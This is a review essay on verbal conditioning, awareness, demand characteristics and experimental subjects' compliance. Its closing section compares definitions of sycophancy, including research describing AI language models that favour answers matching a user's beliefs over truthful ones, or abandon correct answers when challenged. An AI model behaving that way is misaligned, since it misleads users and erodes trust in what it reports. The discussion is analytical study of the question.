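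Hopkins, Schultz and colleagues (2015), in *Eye Movements Index Implicit Memory Expression in Fear Conditioning*, showed people a picture of a scene containing four household items. One version of a critical item, such as a white pot, always came with an electric shock, while another version, such as a grey pot, never did. On every trial people rated how strongly they expected a shock, and the researchers used the ratings to identify the trial on which each person became aware of the connection. People looked disproportionately at the critical item after that trial, but also before it, when they could not yet predict the shock. This early looking need not have been an automatic habit, since people may have been watching the item because they had begun to suspect it.

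Spielberger and DeNike argued in 1966 that a cognitive theory explained verbal conditioning better than a behaviourist one did. On their view, the subject learns which responses bring approval, and how much she wants approval then affects how far she acts on this knowledge. In an earlier study, Spielberger, Levin and Shepard had asked subjects how much they wanted the experimenter to say "good". Among subjects who knew which responses brought it, those who had wanted it very much learned more than those who had wanted it only somewhat or did not care. But it is difficult to say what this wish consists of, because someone may want to hear "good" because it is pleasant or because it tells her that she is being helpful. Ann and Beth could therefore both have given the same answer.

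By the early 1970s some psychologists thought the argument was over. William Brewer, then a young assistant professor at the University of Illinois, reviewed the research in a chapter published in 1974 as "There is no convincing evidence for operant or classical conditioning in adult humans". He had already sent a draft to every member of his department. In the accompanying letter, *Dear Colleague (September 29, 1972)*, Brewer (1972) wrote that only a theory with concepts such as awareness and expectancy could account for the results. He also suggested that the department reconsider what it taught and whom it hired. He later recalled that the letter made his tenure decision "a very close call".

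Brewer's conclusion concerns the quality of the evidence and does not show that conditioning without awareness is impossible. Bulgarella had already collected several results that looked like exceptions. In 1955, Eriksen and Kuethe gave people an electric shock immediately after their first association to certain words, and again each time they repeated that association. They misled them about the purpose of the study and questioned them closely afterwards. People with little awareness of the connection between their answers and the shocks dropped the punished associations as much and as quickly as people with high awareness did. The highly aware people took longer to answer those words, which fits their reports that they had been suppressing one answer while they looked for another. The others did not slow down. This difference supports the interviewer's classification with evidence besides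 the subjects' own reports.

Hefferline and colleagues went further in 1959, with a response that people did not know they were making. Their subjects listened to music with an unpleasantly loud noise over it, and learned to stop or postpone the noise with a thumb twitch too small to see. It is hard to imagine how someone could do this deliberately, either for her own comfort or to help the experimenter.

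So some learning without awareness probably occurs, and Eriksen and Kuethe's experiment suggests that it can affect speech. But these researchers used shocks and loud noise. Bulgarella accepted that a stimulus as weak as "good" or "mmm-hmm" generally works only on people who notice the connection, and tried something stronger. Subjects doing a monotonous task could earn a short rest with a recorded joke by giving a particular response. After Bulgarella removed everyone identified as aware in a long interview, one of the experimental groups still gave that response significantly more often. This is only modest support for learning without awareness, since the other groups did not show the increase as clearly.

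### What an interview can get wrong

Nearly all of this evidence depends on what subjects said in interviews afterwards. An interviewer may fail to find out what a subject knew, give her an idea she did not have before, or encourage her to keep quiet.

In 1961, Levin showed that a short interview could miss many people who were aware. He gave 60 people a sentence task like Taffel's and then questioned them twice. The usual brief questions identified three people as aware, and a longer, more specific set identified another 16. The group classed as unaware after the brief questions appeared to have learned without awareness, but it showed no learning once Levin removed those 16 people.

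One of Levin's results makes it less likely that the longer interview's questions gave people the awareness they reported. Some people had noticed that "good" followed one of the two approved pronouns but had missed the other, and they increased their use of only the pronoun they had noticed. Leading questions would not normally produce such a close match between what people reported and how they had spoken. These people might still have worked out their answers from what they remembered saying.

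Other researchers altered reports of awareness without altering behaviour. Dixon describes a 1963 experiment in which Moss gave people instructions meant to make them more or less likely to become aware. The instructions changed their awareness scores but not how much they conditioned. Krasner and colleagues found something similar when they varied the situation and the cues. If an experimenter can raise the number of "aware" subjects without changing what they say during the task, some reports of awareness have little to do with what produced the behaviour.

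Leftwich, Nawas and Siegel (1969), in *Awareness in Verbal Conditioning*, developed an objective test of awareness to replace the interview and used it after a sentence task like Taffel's. Again, only the aware subjects improved. They also gave some subjects more trials than others, but the longer sessions produced neither more improvement nor a higher proportion of aware subjects. If each "good" slightly strengthened a habit, subjects who had more trials should have improved more.

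Even a good test cannot easily detect awareness that people want to hide. In 1967, Leon Levy had an accomplice tell 16 subjects all about a verbal conditioning experiment before they took part. They admitted to being aware significantly more often than 16 subjects who had been told nothing. That difference disappeared when Richman and colleagues repeated the experiment in Cincinnati, where some of the informed students kept quiet about what they had heard. Richman and colleagues suggested that these students might have forgotten it during the cards without approval, or might have had a reason to stay silent. In their own script, the stranger in the corridor finished with "Better not say I told you about it", so students who respected this request had to pretend not to know.

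Richman and colleagues also pointed out that a wish to cooperate might explain both measures. A cooperative student may use more of the approved pronouns and also give the interviewer fuller answers. Awareness and conditioning would then be correlated even if neither had caused the other.

An experimenter's hopes can influence the results. Rosenthal and colleagues found an odd pattern when they varied whether their 19 experimenters expected conditioning and whether they wanted it. The table shows the average increase in "I" and "we" sentences, out of 20, from the first set of cards to the last.

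| | Expected conditioning | Did not expect conditioning |
|---|---|---|
| Conditioning seemed desirable | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| Conditioning seemed undesirable | 0.8 | 3.1 |

Neither expectation nor desire made a reliable difference by itself, probably because of what Rosenthal and colleagues had told the men. Each man believed that his subjects resembled him in personality. Some men were told that their subjects would condition well, and that people who do so pick up ideas quickly. Others were told that their subjects would condition poorly, and that people who do so have minds of their own. Both messages therefore complimented the men. The remaining men heard, in effect, that they were either slow or easily manipulated. Rosenthal and colleagues suspected that these men said "good" with too little conviction for it to work. The women rated these men's voices as less expressive, although this difference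 could have been due to chance.

The experimenter's expectations may also have affected the women's awareness. When he expected conditioning, 7 per cent of the women were clearly aware afterwards, compared with 25 per cent when he did not. The women filled in the questionnaires after leaving his room, so any influence must have come from how he behaved during the task. The evidence is weak, because the difference only approached statistical significance, and only after Rosenthal and colleagues had set aside the women who were clearly unaware.

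A firmer finding is that the women who scored high on a questionnaire measuring need for social approval reported less awareness than the others but conditioned just as much. Rosenthal and colleagues suggested that these women had recognised that it was polite to tell a psychologist they had not seen through his experiment. If so, the people most eager to please would be especially likely to be classed as unaware, and their cooperation would look like automatic conditioning.

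When earlier behaviourists found learning in "unaware" subjects, some of those subjects may have been hiding what they knew. Spielberger's and Levin's results are less vulnerable to this problem because each found no learning in the people who denied awareness. If many of those people had been hiding what they knew, some of them should have shown learning.

### Recent tests of learning without awareness

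Researchers now mostly study pairings of signals with shocks, noises or puffs of air instead of verbal approval. Compliance affects these experiments less, so they show more clearly whether learning requires awareness.

Weidemann and colleagues (2016) objected in *I Think, Therefore Eyeblink* that most earlier work had measured awareness without trying to change it. They first trained people on two separate reaction-time tasks, so that everyone paid attention to the signals, and then mixed the tasks so that a signal from one predicted a puff of air from the other. Telling people about this connection made them much more likely to blink at the right signal. Because of the earlier training, inattention cannot explain why people who missed the connection did not learn. Staats had suggested that inattention could explain the same failure in Page's students.

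It is less certain that the informed people's blinks were conditioned. People who know that a puff is coming can blink on purpose, and *Effects of working memory load and CS-US intervals on delay eyeblink* (2023) reports that voluntary blinks can look like conditioned ones. Older evidence also indicates that conditioned blinking can occur without awareness. *Learning and Timing of Voluntary Blink Responses Match Eyeblink Conditioning* (2017) cites research in which patients with amnesia learned as well as people without it, even though the patients did not know that the signal and the puff were connected. Among people in general, though, those who understand the connection do better than those who do not.

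*Fast implicit and slow explicit learning of temporal context* (2025) compared blinks with deliberate button presses in the same people. Participants learned to time the presses, and their blinks before an expected air puff also became well timed. The blinks were almost always more precise than the presses, and in most participants the timing of the two was not systematically related, so the blinks were not just a by-product of the decision to press. The participants were deliberately learning the intervals, though, so the experiment shows that the body can learn something separately from a conscious decision, but not that it can do so without the person's awareness.

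Pavlov, Menger and colleagues (2026), in *Contingency awareness shapes neural responses in fear conditioning*, recorded the brain activity of 81 people as they learned when to expect a loud noise. In the first part, animal words came with a vibration on one hand and clothing words with a vibration on the other, and a harmless sound always followed. In the second part, half of the 220 trials reversed these pairings, and the loud noise followed every reversal. Someone who had noticed which words went with which hand could predict the noise.

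Their interview began with an open question about what people had heard and felt, and became more specific only if they did not describe the connection, which reduces the risk of planting an answer. Fifty people were aware of the connection, and most of them explained it in reply to the first question. The other 31 typically expressed surprise when they saw a diagram of it. Only the aware group showed signs of learning. For example, a slow electrical signal that develops when people expect something was larger before the noise than before the harmless sound.

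Pavlov and colleagues went too far in concluding that fear conditioning, as measured in the cortex, cannot occur without awareness. To learn the rule, people had to combine a category of word with a side of the body, and a simpler signal might not need as much thought. The aware group also showed stronger signs of attention before the first loud noise, so attention may have produced both the awareness and the learning. Still, their result agrees with an analysis they cite, which covered 30 earlier studies and found no compelling evidence of fear conditioning in unaware people.

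Two studies with milder events suggest the same. In *Long-term Contingency Learning Depends on Contingency Awareness* (2025), people responded five milliseconds faster when a word appeared in its usual colour, and this advantage was larger when they could identify the usual combination. *Value-modulated attentional capture depends on awareness* (2025) compared people who had been told that certain colours signal a reward with people who had not, and concluded that how strongly those colours draw attention depends on awareness of the connection.

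*Fear learning and generalization in youth with early-stage transdiagnostic psychiatric symptoms* (2025) only appears to contradict them. The eighteen participants counted as unaware gave significantly different ratings when asked how strongly they expected the unpleasant event after each signal. But such a rating is itself a report of what someone expects, so these young people presumably knew something about the connection that the awareness measure missed, just as Greenspoon's questions could miss a student who was thinking about jewels.

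The strongest recent case for unconscious learning comes from Greenwald and De Houwer. De Houwer had doubted that it existed and agreed to be a co-author only if his own laboratory in Ghent could reproduce the effect, which it did in 2013. In their 14 experiments with hidden strings of consonants, each string appeared for less than a tenth of a second, usually between meaningless patterns. One string always came before, say, male names and another before female names, and people had to sort each name within a fraction of a second. After 192 to 336 of these pairings, the experimenters broke the connection without telling anyone. People then made more mistakes when a name followed the string that had previously come before the other kind of name.

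Some people could see the strings a little, so Greenwald and De Houwer measured how visible the strings were to each person and estimated statistically how large the effect would be for someone who saw nothing. That estimate depends on the visibility test being accurate, but the experiments still guard against undetected awareness much better than any from the 1960s.

In the six experiments with clearly visible strings, where people learned only if they were aware, each string began 375 milliseconds before the word. A murmured "mmm-hmm" is more like these visible strings than the hidden ones, since anyone in the room can hear it. The hidden strings also changed how many mistakes people made when they had to sort words very quickly, whereas Greenspoon's students could take their time.

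## How strongly people comply, and from what motive

Subjects can know what an experimenter hopes to find and still ignore it, so the compliance account holds only if they act on what they know. Page could only infer that they did, from their ratings and a questionnaire. Richman and colleagues tested this more directly in Cincinnati by telling only some students what the experimenter wanted, and other researchers have done the same in many experiments.

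*A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* combines 252 results from 52 studies that gave people explicit cues about the hypothesis. On average, the cues moved responses towards the hypothesis by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely individuals differ), with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.12 to 0.31. The effect is therefore small but probably real. If scores follow a bell curve, a person who received the cue will give a response that suits the hypothesis better than that of a person who did not about 56 times in 100, compared with 50 if the cue had no effect.

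The average is a poor guide to any particular experiment, however. The effect in a new study of this kind would probably lie between −0.46 and 0.89 (the prediction interval). A person given the cue would score further in the hypothesized direction than a person without it about 74 times in 100 at the top of that range, but only 37 times in 100 at the bottom, where people move away from the hypothesis when they hear it. If the effects follow a bell curve with the spread that the meta-analysis estimates, roughly a quarter of them are negative.

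Cues can therefore make a useless treatment look effective or hide a real effect. A critic who blames demand characteristics for a result has to show which way they changed the subjects' behavior in that experiment and by how much, not just that the subjects knew the hypothesis.

### A tip from a stranger

Nichols and Maner (2008), in *The Good-Subject Effect*, used much the same deception as the Cincinnati experiment. An accomplice told the 100 participants the study's supposed hypothesis, and they then did a laboratory task in which their responses could support or contradict it. They tended to support it. How strongly they did so depended partly on their attitude to the experiment or the experimenter, and happier participants complied more.

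None of them admitted afterwards that anyone had told them about the study. Similarly, in 1998, Sagarin, Rhoads and Cialdini found that only one of 81 participants admitted that an accomplice had given them the answer to a task. Newberry found in 1973 that between 30 and 80 per cent of people lied about receiving such a tip, depending on the circumstances, and that they were less likely to admit it to an experimenter than on a questionnaire. Golding and Lichtenstein got more admissions by telling people that honest answers mattered for the scientific integrity of the study.

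That last result fits Orne's belief that subjects want to be useful to science, since some apparently kept quiet until they learned that speaking was more helpful. All these denials also suggest that Greenspoon's count of ten aware students out of 75 is a minimum.

### Asking for more and asking for less

Economists have the same worry as psychologists, since someone who divides money between herself and a stranger may be generous only because a researcher is watching. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2019), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, ran seven online experiments with about 19,000 people to find out how much this matters. They used 11 standard tasks, including the dictator game, in which one person decides how much of a sum of money to give to another, who has no say.

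They did not try to hide what they wanted. They asked some people for more of the behaviour and others for less, and assumed that whatever people would do if nobody's wishes mattered lies somewhere between the two results. They wrote the idea as a formula:

U(a) = v(a) + a × φ × E[h]

Here a is the action, such as the number of dollars given, and U(a) is how attractive it is overall. The term v(a) is how attractive it would be if the experimenter did not care. The term φ is how strongly the person wishes to please the experimenter, and E[h] is her belief about what the experimenter wants, from −1 (certainly less) through 0 (no idea) to 1 (certainly more). The product φ × E[h] is close to Dulany's BH × MC, which also combines what a person thinks she should do with how much she wants to do it.

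Suppose, for example, that a woman would give $4 if left to herself, and that v(a) = −(a − 4)²/2, so she likes a gift less the further it is from $4. Her best choice is then 4 + φ × E[h] dollars. If φ is 1 and she is sure that the experimenter wants generosity, she gives $5. If she thinks this is only 75 per cent likely, E[h] is 0.5 and she gives $4.50. She gives $4 if she has no idea what the experimenter wants, or if she knows but does not care. If φ is −1, she is a defier, and she gives less the more certain she is that the experimenter wants generosity.

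The researchers tried two wordings of a cue to give, invest or work more (or less) than people normally would. The weak cue began "We expect that participants who are shown these instructions will", and the strong cue began "You will do us a favor if you".

| Cue | Average gap between people asked for more and people asked for less | Range across tasks |
|---|---|---|
| "We expect" | 0.13 standard deviations | About 0 to 0.29 |
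| "Do us a favor" | 0.6 standard deviations | 0.23 to 1.06 |

These gaps compare a push up with a push down, so if the two pushes are equally strong, a single push would move people about half as far. The weak cue, which only told people what the researchers expected, therefore had very little effect, and in most tasks the effect was not statistically significant. An outright request had a much larger effect. This fits poorly with Orne's view that people would supply what the experimenter wanted without being asked. But the request was also harder to overlook and left less doubt about what the researchers wanted, so some of the difference may come from people's beliefs about what was wanted rather than their willingness to comply.

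De Quidt and colleagues estimated how much money pleasing the experimenter was worth to people who alternately pressed two keyboard keys for ten minutes. Some people received one cent for every 100 points and others received nothing for their score. Becoming certain that the researchers wanted more effort raised effort about as much as paying an extra 0.2 to 0.3 cents per 100 points. The paid group worked harder than the unpaid group even when the researchers asked the paid group to do less and the unpaid group to do more.

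In their last experiment, people played the dictator game or made an investment decision, then did the same task again with the strong cue. About 65 per cent moved in the requested direction, 30 per cent did not move, and 5 per cent did the opposite, so compliers outnumbered defiers by about 13 to one. Page had found nearly the same ratio in his questionnaires, with 86 students who cooperated and seven who resisted, although he had no separate category for students who knew what he expected and were indifferent to it. The second round made the request very conspicuous, so 65 per cent is probably near the upper end of the compliance that one sentence can produce.

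Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, then borrowed the strong cue and found that it hardly worked. Of their 236 undergraduates, 156 saw a sentence in red asking them to go higher or lower than they normally would, and heard a recorded voice read it out. The other 80 received no request. In one task, students said how much they would pay for a lottery ticket with a 90% chance of winning $10. Such a ticket pays out $9 on average, but students typically value it at much less. Offers averaged $6.33 across all conditions, and about $6.11 among students asked to go higher.

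The researchers tried to cancel a known effect by pushing two groups in opposite directions, but the effect still appeared among the undergraduates and in two online samples. They could produce a false result only in the larger online samples, in a case where the true difference was close to zero.

Two features may explain why the request failed here. The students were choosing with real money, so pleasing the researchers could leave them with less of it. The researchers also asked them to "take a higher action", an odd way to ask someone to pay more for a lottery ticket, while de Quidt and colleagues had plainly asked people to give more to the other participant. A subject who begins her next sentence with "I" loses no money by doing so and has no trouble understanding what to do.

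### Respondents who heard the hypothesis and did not help

Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, tested the same idea with political opinions. They repeated five published designs in five online surveys with more than 12,000 people. In one design, people read about an unnamed country that was developing nuclear weapons and said whether the United States should use force against it. Some read that the country was a democracy, and others read that it was not. Earlier research had found less support for attacking a democracy.

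Before the description, some people also read what the researchers expected to find. Mummolo and Peterson tested whether this made the effect larger. Suppose that calling the country a democracy reduced support for an attack by 10 percentage points among people who had not been told the hypothesis, and by 13 points among those who had. The extra 3 points would come from subjects trying to help the researchers. Mummolo and Peterson found no reliable increase of this kind. The only result close to significance was a smaller effect among people who knew the hypothesis, in an experiment on whether people prefer news from outlets friendly to their own party, and it did not recur when they repeated the experiment.

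The researchers also offered some people 25 cents if their answers supported the theory. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, the money increased the effect of calling the country a democracy by 14 percentage points and another effect, on attitudes to welfare, by about five. The money had no effect in samples from a commercial survey company, whose members seemed less attentive.

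Mummolo and Peterson concluded that most respondents could not help the researchers even if they wanted to. Each person sees only one version of the description. To help, she has to realise that other people are reading a different version, work out which one she has, and adjust her answer. A participant who hears "good" after saying "I" has much less to work out.

The surveys are weaker evidence about willingness to comply than their number of participants suggests, because telling people the hypothesis did not make many more of them aware of it. About a third could pick it from a list without being told. In the two Mechanical Turk surveys that offered no bonus, stating it plainly raised that share by 10 to 22 percentage points. If 20 more people in every 100 had understood the hypothesis, and each had shifted their answer by 20 points to fit it, the average would have shifted by only four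 points. So even if attentive participants did tend to comply, the result could look much like no effect.

Mummolo and Peterson found that people who had correctly identified the purpose of one experiment showed an effect about six percentage points larger in the next than other participants did, although this difference could have been due to chance. Even if it was real and came entirely from a wish to help, it would have raised the average effect only from about 18 points to 21.

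### Helping the study or looking good

People who give an experimenter what he wants may do so to look good rather than to help him. In 1965 Milton Rosenberg proposed that subjects mostly want to be judged favourably, particularly by a psychologist who they suspect is testing their character. He called this evaluation apprehension. A subject with this concern will support the hypothesis if that makes her look intelligent or well adjusted, and will work against it if supporting it would make her look weak.

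Rosenberg applied the idea to a study by Arthur Cohen, who had paid Yale students to write essays defending the local police, against their own opinions. Students who were paid less came to agree more with their essays. Cohen took this as evidence of cognitive dissonance, because a student who is paid little has less excuse for writing the essay and so more reason to change her mind. Rosenberg suspected that the better-paid students thought the experimenter was testing whether he could buy their opinions, and that they kept those opinions to look honest.

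Rosenberg therefore had one researcher pay students for writing essays and another ask their opinions in what seemed to be an unrelated study. The students, at Ohio State University, argued for keeping their football team out of the Rose Bowl, a very unpopular position. This time those who had received more money agreed more with their essays. But in 1967 Linder, Cooper and Jones pointed out that Rosenberg's students, unlike Cohen's, had effectively committed themselves to the essay before they knew what it would pay, so they had less sense of having chosen to write it. When Linder and colleagues varied how much choice students had, they found Cohen's pattern with free choice and Rosenberg's without it. Rosenberg's experiment is therefore weaker evidence for evaluation apprehension than it first appeared.

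Harold Sigall, Elliot Aronson and Thomas Van Hoose set the two motives against each other more directly in 1970. Their students copied out telephone numbers, a dull task in which working fast looks like a sign of ability. The students worked faster when the experimenter told them he expected their output to rise, but also when he told them he expected it to fall. He told another group that he expected a rise, but added that people who rush through this kind of task tend to be obsessive-compulsive, and these students slowed down. The students did what the experimenter expected only when doing so also made them look good.

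This is hard to reconcile with the idea that subjects mainly want to help the experimenter, though it does not show that they never want to. A student who hears that her output will probably fall may think she can help most by following the instructions and copying numbers. She would then be working hard out of diligence, not out of vanity or a wish to confirm the hypothesis. The group that heard about obsessive-compulsive people provides clearer evidence, because students who wanted to be diligent or helpful would have worked fast, and these students slowed down.

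Stephen Weber and Thomas Cook reviewed the research in 1972 and sorted subjects into four roles. The table adds what a subject in each role would probably do in a pronoun task after working out that "good" follows "I".

| Role | What the subject wants | Likely response to "good" after "I" |
|---|---|---|
| Good subject | To help confirm the hypothesis | Says "I" more often |
| Apprehensive subject | To make a good impression | Says "I" more often if "good" sounds like a mark for a right answer, and less often if going along seems weak |
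| Faithful subject | To follow the instructions honestly | Makes up sentences as before |
| Negativistic subject | To spoil the study | Avoids "I" |

Weber and Cook found the best support for the apprehensive subject and little clear evidence for the other three. The idea of the faithful subject came from work by Samuel Fillenbaum, who found that students who had just learned of a deception in one experiment behaved much like other students in the next. Suspicion alone had not made them stop doing what the experimenter asked. Negativistic subjects seem to be rare, at least when the task is harmless, since there were few resisters in Page's research and few defiers in the online experiments. In some studies in the meta-analysis, the average subject moved away from the hypothesis, but subjects could do this to look independent as well as to spoil the study.

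Arie Kruglanski objected in 1975 that evaluation apprehension can explain opposite results, because a subject may think that changing her mind makes her look weak or that it makes her look flexible. Milgram had complained of the same weakness in Orne's idea. The experimenter has to establish beforehand which response will look good, as Sigall and colleagues did with their remark about obsessive-compulsive people.

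In verbal conditioning the two motives nearly always lead to the same behavior, because "good" is both praise and a sign of what the experimenter wants. One experiment, by Rosenthal and colleagues, helps to separate them. If a wish to look good were the main motive, the women with the greatest need for social approval should have conditioned more than the others, but they did not.

### What a repeated "good" could do

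The single-sentence cues in these studies are very different from a murmur after every plural noun. Researchers have long thought that subtle signals from a person in the room are the main source of demand effects in a laboratory, and that automated studies are among the least likely places to find them. A student in Cincinnati who guessed wrongly could also learn from the experimenter's silence on the next card, and she had 50 cards to do so.

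The formula from the economic experiments shows how quickly this could add up. Suppose a subject thinks each "good" has a 50 per cent chance of truly reflecting what the experimenter wants, and is otherwise noise. Her belief E[h] is then 0.5 after one "good", 0.8 after two and about 0.98 after four. In practice certainty will take longer, because she will not treat every "good" as fresh evidence and has to notice what it follows. But an experiment with dozens of cards gives her plenty of time.

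This also limits how far the economists' figures apply. Their method gives trustworthy bounds only if people learn more about the experimenter's wishes from the explicit sentence than from the rest of the session. De Quidt and colleagues think this is true of typical experiments in economics. It may well be false of verbal conditioning, where the experimenter's repeated approval already shows people what the experimenter likes. If so, the small effect of "we expect" does not set an upper limit on compliance with "good".

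Verbal conditioning experiments provide a better estimate. In Cincinnati, the tip in the corridor alone raised the use of the pronouns by about one and a half sentences in ten. The largest average rises in Rosenthal and colleagues' similar task were about three sentences in 20, which is the same proportion. In tasks of this kind, then, knowledge and a willingness to act on it can produce a change as large as the one psychologists attributed to conditioning.

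Not everyone in an ordinary session knows what the experimenter wants, so those who do would have to change by more than the group average. If a third of the subjects complied and nobody else changed, each complier would need to add four or five approved sentences out of ten to raise the group average by one and a half. People who begin about a third of their sentences with "I" or "we" could add that many, and the two clusters that Page and Lumia found suggest that some subjects do.

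It is harder to say how often this happened in the published experiments. Klein and Doyen, in *Low Hopes, High Expectations*, examined reports in two psychology journals and found that they usually include little or no information about demand characteristics or what shaped the experimenters' expectations. Readers of the older reports likewise cannot tell how warmly an experimenter said "good", or whether he looked up hopefully when a subject was about to choose a pronoun. Compliance could explain all of an average rise in pronoun use, but it is a much weaker explanation for the behavior of Rosenfeld and Baer's interviewer, who changed his prompts seven times without knowing that anyone wanted him to.

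## Whether the cooperative subject is a sycophant

A subject who works out what the experimenter hopes to hear, and says it for that reason, sounds much like a sycophant. Researchers now also use the word for AI assistants that tell people what they want to hear. Whether the word fits the subject depends on the definition. Some definitions require a sycophant to be insincere or to want something in return, while others leave motives out.

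### What the word requires

*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) collects definitions from five online dictionaries. Together they describe someone who insincerely flatters a more powerful person to get something, but the dictionaries differ over which parts are essential. The Collins definition requires the flatterer to seek an advantage. The Cambridge definition requires the praise to be insincere, but an advantage is only the usual aim. Merriam-Webster describes a person who praises the powerful to gain their approval, so a "good" from the experimenter could be enough of a gain.

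All five definitions concern praise or flattery, and subjects seldom praise the experimenter. In *Alignment Without Understanding*, Du, Xie and colleagues (2025) use "sycophancy" as an umbrella term that also covers ingratiation, which means winning a powerful person's favour by subtler means such as conspicuous agreement. A subject who produces the result an experimenter hopes for could count as agreeing with him. But Du and colleagues describe human sycophancy as deliberate and self-serving, which would exclude a subject who only wanted to be useful to science.

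Germani and Spitale (2026) argue in *Complacent, Not Sycophantic* that a sycophant must have a purpose, so a language model, the kind of system behind AI assistants, cannot be one, however readily it agrees. They argue partly from history, noting that the Greek word meant an accuser or informer long before it meant a flatterer, but always described someone who wanted something. Ancient usage is weak evidence of what a word means now. Their point about modern English is stronger, but it gives no reason to exempt human subjects, who do have purposes.

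Researchers who test language models mostly define sycophancy by behaviour. A popular definition, from Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, is a tendency to favour answers that match the user's beliefs over truthful ones. One common test is to ask "Are you sure?" after a correct answer and see whether the model abandons it. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) reviewed the research in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models* and found five different ways of measuring sycophancy. They recommend a more neutral term, such as "agreeableness bias", because "sycophancy" implies calculated insincerity. A score also does not show why a model agrees. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) gives the example of two models with the same score, one seeking approval and the other avoiding conflict. The same problem had arisen for human subjects with Dulany's formula.

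To say that someone has put agreement before truth, a researcher needs to know the true answer, and there is none to the question of whether Hawaii should hold a second festival. Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, therefore drop the requirement that the answer be false. They set three conditions instead:

- The user gives a cue, by expressing a belief, a preference or a view of himself.
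- The reply shifts towards that cue.
- The shift costs something in accuracy, independence or proper correction.

In one example, a user writes that her advisor is overreacting and that her paper's introduction is already clear enough for a top conference. A reply that praises the introduction but suggests checking it before submission is not sycophantic, but one that calls the advisor too cautious and advises against much revision is, even though nobody can show that the introduction is unclear.

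Three people tested these conditions on 48 examples. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.72 on whether a reply had damaged judgement, but only 0.46 on whether the user had given a cue. The same difficulty arises in verbal conditioning, where Mandler and Kaplan's subjects disagreed about whether "mmm-hmm" was encouragement or a warning.

| Definition | Must the speaker intend to please? | Must the speaker want an advantage? | Must the speaker be insincere? |
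|---|---|---|---|
| Collins | Yes | Yes | Not stated |
| Cambridge | Implied | Usually | Yes |
| Du and colleagues, for human sycophancy | Yes | Yes | Often |
| Germani and Spitale | Yes | Yes | Not stated |
| Sharma and colleagues, for language models | No | No | No |
| Li and colleagues | No | No | No |

None of these definitions requires fear, although an employee might well flatter a manager to stay out of trouble. Only the definitions that describe the flatterer as self-seeking require ambition, or at least a wish for some gain. Li and colleagues write that a sycophantic reply "prioritizes" affirming the user, which sounds like a motive, but a reply can meet all three of their conditions whatever produced it.

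### Whether the subject means it

By the Cambridge definition, a subject who believes what she says is not a sycophant, but sincerity is hard to judge from outside. Rehani and colleagues asked people to read conversations with a chatbot and rate it, then dropped the questions about sincerity because the answers had no consistent relation to the other signs of sycophancy. An experimenter working from rating sheets has even less evidence of sincerity.

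A better approach is to see when the behaviour appears and when it stops. The social psychologist Herbert Kelman did this in *Compliance, identification, and internalization* (1958), which distinguished three ways of accepting another person's influence. In compliance, someone goes along to win a reward or approval, or to avoid punishment or disapproval, so the behaviour lasts only while the other person can observe it. In identification, she adopts a view to maintain a relationship that matters to her. She believes it, but only while she has that relationship in mind. In internalization, she accepts the view because it fits her own values and holds it whether or not anyone is watching.

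Kelman tested this on Black college freshmen, who heard one of four recorded interviews about an aspect of the US Supreme Court's 1954 decision on school segregation. The speaker seemed to control rewards and punishments, to be attractive, to be credible, or none of these (Kelman, 2006, *Interests, Relationships, Identities*). The students then answered three questionnaires: one under the speaker's surveillance, one that only reminded them of the speaker, and one with neither surveillance nor a reminder. Students who had heard the speaker with power over rewards and punishments showed a change of opinion only under surveillance. Those who had heard the attractive speaker also showed it when they were only reminded of the speaker. Those who had heard the credible speaker showed it even with neither surveillance nor a reminder.

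In an earlier experiment, Kelman found that pressure can increase agreement while reducing attitude change. He gave seventh-grade pupils a message about comic books that contradicted their views, then asked them to write essays. Pupils who received strong encouragement and an assured reward were more likely to support the message in their essays, but on a later questionnaire their attitudes had changed less than those of pupils who had been freer to write what they liked.

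By Kelman's test, Insko's Aloha Week students were not merely complying, because their answers still differed a week after the call. If they had changed their minds because they liked the interviewer, as Insko and Cialdini proposed, the change should have appeared only when something reminded them of the call. A class questionnaire on local issues did not obviously do that, so some of the students may have adopted the view as their own.

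A subject may do everything the experimenter wants without complying in Kelman's sense, which is narrower than the ordinary idea of doing what someone wants because they want it. Orne's good subject hopes to be useful to science and need not care whether the experimenter approves of her. Kelman's identification includes people who try to meet the expectations of a role, such as a patient's or a pupil's, and would also cover the role of experimental subject.

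Corneille and Lush's distinction between faking, imagining and really having an experience is the last step of a larger model. The subject first works out the hypothesis, guesses a wrong one, or forms no idea of it. If she has an idea, she may want to go along with it or resist it. A subject who imagines the experience does so deliberately, much as people let a horror film frighten them. A subject who really has the experience brings about the feeling without realising it, which Corneille and Lush call phenomenological control. They think many people have this ability, and that hypnosis is only one setting in which people use it.

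In a 1966 experiment by Juhasz and Sarbin, people had to say whether samples of distilled water contained salt. None did, but about 30 per cent of the participants later said they would "testify at a murder trial that they had tasted salt". This was easy to say, and some may have said it to be obliging. But they were probably not all lying, and those who really tasted salt were sincere, even though the experimenter's suggestion had produced the taste.

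Corneille and Lush also suggest a way to detect faking. A subject who only pretends to like YOF can rate it highly, but she will find it harder to fake an indirect measure, such as how quickly she sorts YOF together with pleasant words. If she has really come to like it, both measures should change. Researchers have found changes on indirect measures after pairings like those of Staats and Staats, so faking probably does not explain all such results. But people can partly fake indirect measures. Page did not use one, so the 86 students who gave him the expected ratings could have been faking, imagining or reporting a real change, in any proportion. Corneille and Lush acknowledge that no study has yet directly tested phenomenological control in this kind of conditioning.

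### How the definitions classify particular subjects

The table applies three definitions to subjects like those in the experiments. "Ordinary" here means insincere and for some advantage.

| Subject | Ordinary | Matches the listener's view over the truth | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says "I" more often to earn a "good" | No | No | No |
| Marks "Bill" as bad without disliking the name | Insincere, but no clear gain | Nearly | Yes |
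| Tells an interviewer what he wants to hear, to win his approval | Yes | Yes, if she misstates her view | Yes |
| Comes to share the interviewer's view because she likes him | No | Unclear | Yes |
| Works fast to look clever | Wants a gain, but says nothing insincere | No | No |
| Says more plural nouns without noticing why | No | No | No |
| Changes an opinion without noticing the approval | No | Only if there is a true answer | Yes |

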